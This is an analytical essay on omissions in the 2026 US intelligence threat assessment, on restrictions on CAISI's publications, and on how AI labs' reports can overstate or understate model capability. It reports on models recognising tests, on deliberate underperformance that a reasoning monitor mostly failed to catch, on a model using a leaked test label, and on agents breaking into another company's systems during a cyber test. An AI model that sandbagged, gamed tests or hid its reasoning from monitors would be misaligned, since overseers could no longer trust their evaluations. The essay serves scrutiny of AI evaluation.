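Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised the omission with Tulsi Gabbard at the hearing on 18 March. He said the intelligence agencies were "no longer being allowed to speak honestly about it". Gabbard replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats", according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. She also said the agencies were still watching for intelligence showing a potential foreign threat.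 Some accounts of the hearing also report her saying that there had been none so far, but others omit this.

Those are two different defences, since a threat can rank low without being absent. Gabbard (2026) explains in her written statement that the assessment follows the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy. A president is entitled to decide what his agencies study, but analysts are supposed to rank the threats based on what they find. If they take the ranking from his strategy, they can't warn him that it has overlooked something.

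Secrecy doesn't explain the omission well, because senators with security clearances were also asking for information. A letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) repeated a request for a briefing on 10 February. Senator Mark Warner told the hearing that his committee had asked for months without a response, according to his prepared remarks in Blue Virginia's *Sen. Mark Warner Discusses “serious concerns about the erosion of safeguards”*. His office published another request on 9 June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

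The law also requires a report on foreign threats at least 180 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant by 7 May. On 2 July the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the agencies were breaking this and other election security laws. All these complaints came from Democrats, who stood to gain from them, but the agencies could easily have disproved the last one by producing the report.

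Staff shortages explain more. Gabbard's Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced in August 2025 that it was dissolving the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had required it to set up. ODNI had already shed nearly 30% of its staff. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported in May that ODNI had given the post of election threats executive to two officials, after months in which it was unclear whether anyone held it. However, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation justified the closure partly on the grounds that other units already monitored foreign influence, and if they did, they should have been able to supply a paragraph.

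ODNI's other reasons were political. It accused the centre of helping the previous administration to censor opponents, and complained of a "hyper-focus on election-related work" that began in 2017, after what ODNI called a false finding that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Trump win. The closure was expected to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the total savings ODNI promised. ODNI also abolished a forecasting group, partly because, it said, the group's draft report had an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". ODNI accused the draft of breaking analytic standards too, and may have been right. But analysts who read ODNI's explanation would have learned that contradicting the president's priorities could count against them.

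That leaves the possibility that there was nothing to report, which Public's *Demand For Censorship Behind Democrats’ Hyping Of Foreign Election Interference* (2026) argued was probably right. Later intelligence makes it harder to accept. In October, after the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, gave a classified briefing, Warner and Representative Jim Himes said that Russia was running the same kind of online campaign as in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Warner also pointed to news reports of fake advertisements made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. Himes added that he knew of no evidence that any country could break into election systems and change the results.

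The agencies may not have had this intelligence in March. The campaign also seems to have been smaller and less coordinated than earlier ones, according to classified assessments described by the New York Times and summarised in Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل معركة الانتخابات الأميركية.. روسيا في دائرة الاتهام*. That gives some support to ranking the threat lower, but it is a poor reason for dropping the subject from a document that mentions 77 pounds of fentanyl seized at the Canadian border. Policy is the explanation that best fits the evidence, and the loss of staff was largely a result of that policy.

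Written and spoken versions of the same testimony can also differ. In her written remarks for the March hearing, Gabbard stated that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium since the American bombing of 2025. When she spoke, she skipped that passage and told senators that Iran was trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear sites. The US had gone to war with Iran again less than three weeks earlier. She said she had been short of time, which explains the omission but not the different impression she gave. Her spoken version had some basis, since the agencies write in the assessment that Iran had been "intending to try to recover", but an intention is weaker evidence of danger than an actual effort.

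### AI-made disinformation and Chinese intrusions

In the 2025 edition, the agencies said pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. They also said China's military probably planned to use language models to write fake news and imitate people, and that Russia was making convincing deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people). In the 2026 edition, they note that AI can create realistic video and audio, but they don't discuss anyone using it to deceive the public. The word "disinformation" appears once, in a list of Russian methods.

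The new layout doesn't explain this, because the claims about China's military and Russian deepfakes came from passages on technology, and the 2026 edition has a longer section on AI than its predecessor. According to Defense One, a State Department intelligence official had also warned openly at the 2024 hearing that generative AI would make election interference possible for groups with few resources. The day before the 2026 hearing, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Her remark shows that allies still took the threat seriously, but a politician's speech is much weaker evidence than an allied assessment would be.

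The agencies also stopped naming two Chinese hacking operations. Volt Typhoon gained hidden access to American infrastructure that China could attack in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications networks. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, considers these significant omissions that understate the urgency of the threat. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praise the analysis of cyber threats in general but complain that it hedges on specific ongoing operations.

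This gap is smaller than the one on elections. The agencies still call China the most active and persistent cyber threat and say it is "pre-positioning" for attacks. They also add a forecast that if the US intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause serious but recoverable disruption to American transport. Secrecy can't explain the missing names, because the agencies had printed them a year earlier and Volt Typhoon came up in the open hearing. The agencies may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing after the two presidents' agreement at Busan in October 2025, but that fits badly with the harsh language that remains. The editors may just have wanted fewer examples.

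### CAISI's missing propaganda tests

One gap in CAISI's published results is easy to identify because its mandate covers the missing material. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. CAISI did so that September and December. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why such results no longer appeared (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

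CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 on 1 May already lacked these results, so the change happened between December 2025 and then. The reported order to stop publishing model assessments can't have caused the change, because it came in June. CAISI published two more assessments of Chinese models in July, and they also lacked these results.

Khanna calls this a "refusal to publish", but no public evidence shows whether CAISI ran the tests and withheld the results or stopped running them. Secrecy is an unconvincing reason for either, because a list of the questions on which a model repeats Beijing's views does not help a hacker, and CAISI had published such findings before. Lack of evidence is also an unconvincing reason, because a test that finds no propaganda still produces a result.

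A shortage of staff or attention is more plausible, since the V4 report came out about a week after the White House removed CAISI's director. But by July CAISI had time to test another Chinese model's security and safeguards. A policy motive is hard to see because the administration had asked for the tests and could have used the results against Chinese companies. Officials who associated disinformation research with censorship may no longer have wanted it, but there is no direct evidence of that. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" also let CAISI drop the subject without formally disobeying anyone.

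### CAISI's leaders and its limits on publication

The propaganda results disappeared during a year in which CAISI also lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days |
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 |
| May | The Commerce Department takes details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website |
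| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports |
| July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, one of Kimi K3 |
| 20 July | Axios reports the resignation of Burns's successor, Chris Fall |
| Autumn | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that staff now answer informally to a White House office |

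Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Fall held the job for about three months. Khanna's letter describes his departure first as a resignation and later as an ousting, so it is weak evidence that the White House forced him out. The director of NIST has run the unit since then.

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber skills. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI already did similar work, and some officials complained that the order gave its job to a new group, according to Gizmodo's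 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Companies may volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, though an earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

The July assessments seem to contradict the reported pause. The pause may have applied only to American models, whose developers give CAISI early access. Both July assessments covered Chinese models. Officials may also have made exceptions, or the British institute may have wanted the Kimi K3 results published. ABC News, which carried the Associated Press story, writes that CAISI stopped publishing reports on "certain AI systems", which is consistent with a partial pause.

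A partial ban would bias the public record even if every report in it were accurate. In its assessments, CAISI has mostly found Chinese models to be behind American ones. If it can publish those assessments but not its findings about dangerous or unreliable American models, the public will learn mainly about the weaknesses of foreign models. According to Transformer, the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable already list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and told the companies privately.

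The informal reporting line could make such choices even less visible. The Associated Press based its account of the arrangement on two anonymous former officials, and it doesn't report that the White House has changed any finding. Critics fear the White House will alter or mute results to please the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the unit more influence and money.

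As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the annual threat assessment, and Trump has also put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force meant to keep the US dominant in AI. He now has a policy to defend whenever his agencies assess American and Chinese AI, which is the kind of conflict Andrew Marshall wanted his analysts to avoid.

### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget look inconsistent mostly because they count different things. In 2026 it had about $15 million, made up of its regular $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million government technology loan. UK AISI's budget is about eight times the $10 million figure and almost six times the $15 million figure, so both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

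The bill that would double CAISI's regular budget to $20 million would give it only a third more than it had in 2026 with the loan. Lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The $100 million figure comes from a separate draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, so a staff shortage could easily explain why CAISI tests fewer models or skips some subjects, but not why staff were instructed not to publish tests they had already completed.

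### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Officials had a serious reason to restrict publication. The administration worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Criminals could learn from a detailed assessment which model to use and which methods work, and developers could see private test questions. Developers also want discretion. They give CAISI access voluntarily, and a company that expects an embarrassing report may stop cooperating.

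Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts the security concerns but still wants CAISI to publish as much as it can. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argues that public findings help outside researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He also wants CAISI and the NSA to work together. Khanna, a Democrat, is more worried about propaganda and about the safeguards on Chinese models, which failed to stop Kimi K3 from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. Having support from both parties helps their case, but both men mainly want to know about Chinese models, and neither presses in his letter for the release of bad news about American ones.

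Publication also lets outsiders catch flaws, such as the change in tests that makes CAISI's lag estimates for V4 and GLM-5.2 hard to compare. Fewer people would be able to spot the same flaw in a classified report to officials. The NSA has skilled staff, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may have its own reasons to keep a new attack method secret.

The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to details. CAISI and UK AISI reported how many steps of a simulated attack Kimi K3 completed without publishing instructions for carrying one out. CAISI could do the same for American models, perhaps after a delay that gives developers time to fix the flaws it found. The case for secrecy is much weaker for mathematics, cost or censorship, and the executive order's classified process covers only cyber skills. Keeping developers' trust is a harder problem because,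 as long as testing is voluntary, companies can punish CAISI for publishing by withdrawing access. Congress would have to change the law to prevent that.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested one of the models days earlier. Fall, then CAISI's director, received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved. Officials could therefore have based the decision on CAISI's findings.

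Transformer's account suggests that CAISI mostly didn't make the decisions. It describes a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico's list of the officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, which Transformer cites, includes nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

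This account comes from one outlet, Transformer, which was arguing for a stronger CAISI and so had a reason to emphasise how little influence the unit had. CAISI's results may have reached the decision-makers through Fall or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick without anyone mentioning it to reporters. On the available evidence, CAISI's tests probably informed some of the people involved but did not determine the outcome. Outsiders would need the dated test results and the department's written reasons for the controls to settle the question.

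## Why a laboratory's report can overstate or understate capability

Most of what the public knows about a new model comes from the company that built it. The benchmark scores the company advertises are more likely to be too high than too low. The opposite is true of the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills, for different reasons.

### How a score comes out too high

A company can make its model look better than it is by choosing which benchmarks to publish, even if every score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores on any benchmark is random, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3 points. A company that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the five on which its model did best will show an average lead of about 3.6 points. DeepSeek may have benefited in this way when it left cyber tests out of its V4 comparison.

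A company can also run a different version of its model on each benchmark. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Meta's team had done this with Llama 4 and that the results "were fudged a little bit". He was leaving to start his own AI company, so he had some reason to be harsh. But he was also admitting to misconduct at a company where he had been a senior figure for over a decade.

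A model that has trained on a test's questions, or on very similar ones, can score well without becoming much better at anything else. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A model trained on a mixture with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks. The Arena's operators objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model as strongly. That is a fair point about the Arena, but a company that trained this way could still have about doubled the ArenaHard score it advertised.

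This sort of contamination can be unintentional. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-engine test that the British and American institutes also gave to Kimi K3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in through a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory doesn't explain all of its skill.

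Readers may also not notice when a company gave its own model more computing power than a rival's. If two models each have a 30% chance of solving a task per attempt, one given four independent attempts will solve 76% of tasks, while one given a single attempt will solve 30%. On a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI made a fair comparison by giving both its models four attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

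Companies sometimes misreport the token budgets of their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave one test's limit as 1 million tokens, but the company corrected this to an unlimited budget six days later. Anyone who had compared the score with a rival's score from a run capped at 1 million tokens would have mistaken the effect of extra computing for greater capability.

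### Publishing the best of many variants

A company usually finishes development with several candidate versions of a model. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will probably be too high even if every version is equally good.

Suppose the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve around the same average. The chance that all *N* of them fall below a level *x* is

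Φ(*x*)^*N*

where *x* is the number of standard deviations above the average and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score falls below it. With ten variants, this chance is one half when Φ(*x*) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which happens at 1.5 standard deviations. So the best of ten is as likely as not to come out more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. Its average is slightly higher, at 1.54.

The number of points gained by testing many variants depends on the noise in the scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model in the Arena under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points. LMArena, which runs the Arena, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that testing 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, gains around 11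 points, which implies a standard deviation of only about 5.

| Variants tested | Average of the best score, in standard deviations | Gain if noise is 5 points | Gain if noise is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

These gains are small. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, but the leading models' scores are so close that four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

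LMArena replied that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from noise. LMArena has a better case against the study's simulation, in which private testing added far more points. Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in that simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

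LMArena also argues that the gain disappears as new votes come in, but new votes remove only the part that came from luck and leave the part that came from real differences between the variants. If the real differences and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 14 (√(10² + 10²)). The best of ten variants will then start about 22 points above the average and keep about half of that lead.

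LMArena sees the lasting half as good because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. The winning model is better at pleasing Arena voters but may be no better at the work a customer wants done.

### Llama 4 and the Arena's new rules

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Meta then advertised the score of a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which ranked second. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

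Luck among 27 equally good variants can't plausibly explain a difference of 30 places. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation. In the more than 2,000 of its contests that LMArena released, it wrote longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. But Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, and the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

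Singh and many of the co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show Cohere's model to voters less often than its rivals' models. They disclose all this. LMArena disputed several of their figures but not the count of Meta's variants.

LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison called this reply disappointing. A company that sees every variant's score before choosing which one to release still benefits from selection.

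The rules have since become stricter. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was marking the score of any model it had tested in secret as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released version, and it kept a public list of retired models. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy requires a company that shows a model there just before launch to confirm in writing that it will release the same one (Arena, 2026). If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until the site can retest it. This rule would have caught the Llama 4 switch. But companies may still test several variants in secret, and Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main proposal, to publish every variant's score permanently.

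### How a score comes out too low

A model can have a dangerous skill and still fail a test of it for many reasons. The simplest is that it had too few attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a certain system on 5% of its attempts. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting in. A company that reported only the 5% success rate would greatly understate the danger.

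Ruling out the danger by repeated testing takes many attempts. For an attacker with 50 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of success, the model's success rate per attempt must be below about 0.1%. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 2,900 failures in a row. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

A model often repeats the same mistake, so its attempts at a task are not independent. If it always solves 5% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, it will score 5% however often it tries. A model that scores 5% with a single attempt could therefore score anywhere from 5% to 92% with 50 attempts, and only repeated attempts can show where in that range the model falls. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

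A model's score also depends on the tester's prompts and tools. In 2024 METR measured a score of 0.51 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic later got only 0.21 from the same model on those tasks, and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. The gap was larger on one set of hacking tasks. In Meta's tests, its model solved 5% of them, and outside researchers with a better set-up raised that to 100%.

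Safeguards also lower scores when testers leave them on, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra has 60 questions, and the company treats a score of 80% as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to fully answer at least 16 questions. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted those as correct. That is an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of them wrong. If it had done as well on the 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the warning level.

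Outside testers have the same problem and often can't switch the safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It did so on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, so the published score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

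The choice of human baseline can affect whether a model counts as dangerous. On a virology test that 36 experts took, the average expert scored 22% and an expert near the 80th percentile scored about 31%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as its warning level, so a model that scored 25% would beat the average virologist without triggering a warning. Astra scored 56%, above both figures, so the choice made no difference in its case. Another of OpenAI's baselines comes from only 12 scientists, and its 80th percentile depends heavily on how the best two or three of them did.

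### When a failed test supports a rule-out claim

A rule-out claim depends on three assumptions: the dangerous act requires the skill that the test measures, the tester tried hard enough that a model with the skill would have passed, and the model actually failed. Anthropic made the first assumption explicit in 2025 when it argued that models without certain hacking skills were unlikely to help experts or carry out attacks alone. The argument is valid if the other two assumptions also hold.

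Critics argued that year that the companies' results mostly failed to support their safety conclusions. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI concluded that the model was close to helping novices create known biological threats but had not reached that point. Yet o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why those results implied safety or what score would have changed its conclusion.

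Critics questioned whether Anthropic had put enough effort into its testing. If METR could get more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model, a low score from Anthropic was weak evidence that the model lacked the skill. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may be a good answer, but Anthropic did not explain the difference.

A badly supported conclusion can still be true. Meta's model probably was not dangerous, even though Meta's tests missed most of what it could do. The critics also conceded that the companies might have had good but unpublished reasons for some of their choices.

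OpenAI's 2026 card for Astra addresses several of these complaints. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI gives the warning level and explains its source. It adjusts for refusals, and for the most dangerous biological skills it also tests a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. That version scored slightly better than the normal one on two of the new tests and slightly worse on a third, so refusals probably didn't lower the normal version's scores much on those tests.

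OpenAI also calls its results a "lower bound" on what the model can do. A lower bound can prove that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it remains below one. But OpenAI concludes that Astra is below its highest biological risk level because it scored below the warning level on all four relevant tests. Three of the scores were far below, but on a test of virus design Astra scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. For three of the four tests, including the one on virus design, OpenAI set the level partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. On AI research, OpenAI writes that Astra solved 78% of a set of debugging problems and was below the warning level, but it still doesn't state that level in the text.

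Anthropic has moved from strict thresholds towards overall judgment, partly because Claude Mythos Preview gets nearly full marks on many of the tests, according to *Section 2* of a set of online notes on the model's card. This had already happened with Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, that model made a program run 427 times faster, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equal to about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic then relied largely on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model was below its next autonomy threshold. Experienced staff may well judge a model better than an outdated test does, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

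Anthropic has become more open about its uncertainty. In its card for Mythos 5, it judges that the model can't help people create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons to the degree its threshold describes, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The companies therefore explain how they reached their conclusions better in the 2026 cards than in the 2025 ones, but the models' abilities have made those conclusions harder to support.

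### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by counting how often a model writes, in its reasoning before it answers, that the situation may be a test.

Such remarks have become common. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found them in 41% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 51% at Astra's highest setting. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of them than in earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes results from the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, which found that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% in the same study. These percentages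 come from different tests, some much less realistic than others, so they can't be used to rank the models.

Written remarks also miss some cases, because Mythos 5 does not always mention when it suspects it is being tested, according to Anthropic's card for the model. Researchers can instead look for signs of this suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour tests.

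More realistic tests help make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI took about 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. Astra showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original work, which several models had done, was only 0.76%. Astra's actions raised 53% fewer serious warnings than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%, so the awareness that Astra expressed doesn't seem to explain its better behaviour, though unspoken awareness might.

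Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. To distort a capability score, it would have to fail on purpose. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra fails on purpose without being told to, but writes that it probably couldn't reliably detect this if it happened.

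### Whether incentives explain the errors

If companies skew their results to suit their interests, their models should look strong in advertising and weak in safety tests. Llama 4's Arena score fits this pattern, and so do the low scores that Anthropic and Meta got in their own tests. But a company with too little time would also get low scores, because it takes work to bring out what a model can do. Haste is a poor explanation for Meta's 27 variants, which must have taken much effort.

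Companies sometimes report against their interests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its policy. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards, and it restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. UK AISI's later tests supported the rating. In September, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in cyber tests.

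OpenAI's "Critical" rating counts against the simplest incentive story, but less strongly than it first appears. The rating is also an advertisement to companies that want help defending their networks, and OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating. A lower rating would have been hard to defend because agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test earlier that summer. OpenAI's warning that its perfect ExploitBench score might be inflated is a stronger sign of honesty, since the company would have lost little by staying silent.

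Short testing periods and faulty tests can also make results unreliable. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and concluded that the model's low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the tests wrongly. It also retired a protein test after finding that some early versions of the model had used a label left in the test software, "single_true", to learn how many answers were correct. Astra scored zero on that test, below its weaker predecessor's 7.6%, which reflects the test more than Astra's knowledge of biology.

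The best way to distinguish bias from haste is to compare a company's advertised results with its safety results for the same model. Haste should lower both sets of scores, while bias should show up as more attempts, better tools and more computing power in the advertised tests than in the safety tests. Outsiders can't make that comparison for Llama 4, because Meta said it had tested the models for biological and cyber dangers but did not publish the results.

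## What laboratory reports leave out

Most leading companies publish at least some scores on tests of dangerous skills, though Meta didn't for Llama 4. A score is hard to interpret if the company doesn't explain how it ran the test. Suppose a company writes that its model scored 45% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and therefore can't help a novice make a biological weapon. Before accepting that, a reader would want to know what the questions were like, how hard the testers tried to get the model to do well, and what an expert would have scored.

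### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 items that a company should report about its chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and grouped the items under six headings.

The first heading is threat relevance. A company should name the skill each test measures and the kind of attacker it is concerned about, because a test of what novices need to know is weak evidence about the risk from a team of trained biologists. It should give the scores that would show the model has or lacks the skill, and state whether it chose them before running the test. A company that chooses them afterwards can set the threshold just above its model's score. It should also print a sample question and answer so that readers can see how closely the test resembles real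 laboratory work.

Under test construction, the company gives the number of questions, the answer format and the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key. Format matters because a model can sometimes guess a multiple-choice answer from clues in the options. If people marked the answers, readers need to know who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If another model did the marking, the company should name it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's. Models sometimes give higher marks to models from their own family.

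The three items on elicitation cover the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and token limits. They matter most when a report claims that a model lacks a capability, since a model may score low only because it refused to answer or was poorly set up.

STREAM asks that reports of a model's performance include suitable summary scores, a margin of error, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. In one invented example, a model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up and 63.7% with better software, more tokens and the best of five attempts. In another invented example, a score below 60% rules out the skill being tested. By that rule, a company could declare the first model safe only by leaving out the 63.7% result.

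The fifth heading is the human baseline. The company should report how well human experts scored, how many took part, how it recruited them, and how much time and pay they got. Rushed or bored experts score lower than they otherwise would, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A company with no human scores should explain why and offer another comparison.

Under interpretation, the company states its conclusion and the results that would have changed it. It also predicts how much better the model will do within a few months as people find new ways to use it, and reports how much time its staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed about them. A reader can then tell whether staff considered the results carefully or rushed their judgment before the launch.

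For each item, a report gets half a point if it meets the whole minimum requirement, a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details, and otherwise nothing. On elicitation, for example, a report gets half a point for listing the methods and a full point if it also gives details such as token limits and how the testers designed the prompts. At most 23 items apply to any one test, because some concern only human markers or only tests without a human baseline. The information must be in the report itself, although a company may withhold sensitive details if an independent body confirms in the report that it has seen them.

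A total can mislead because every item counts equally. A company gets as much credit for describing its markers as for explaining its elicitation, which usually affects a model's score far more. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any applicable item, whatever its total.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time. Two of the researchers scored most tests independently, though only one did the first scoring of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for comment. They had helped to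 write STREAM, so they were unlikely to question whether its items were the right ones.

| Report | Items at least partly met, for the best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Length was a poor guide to quality. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counted 16 pages on chemical and biological risks from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Anthropic covered more tests, but its most detailed description of a test was no more detailed than OpenAI's.

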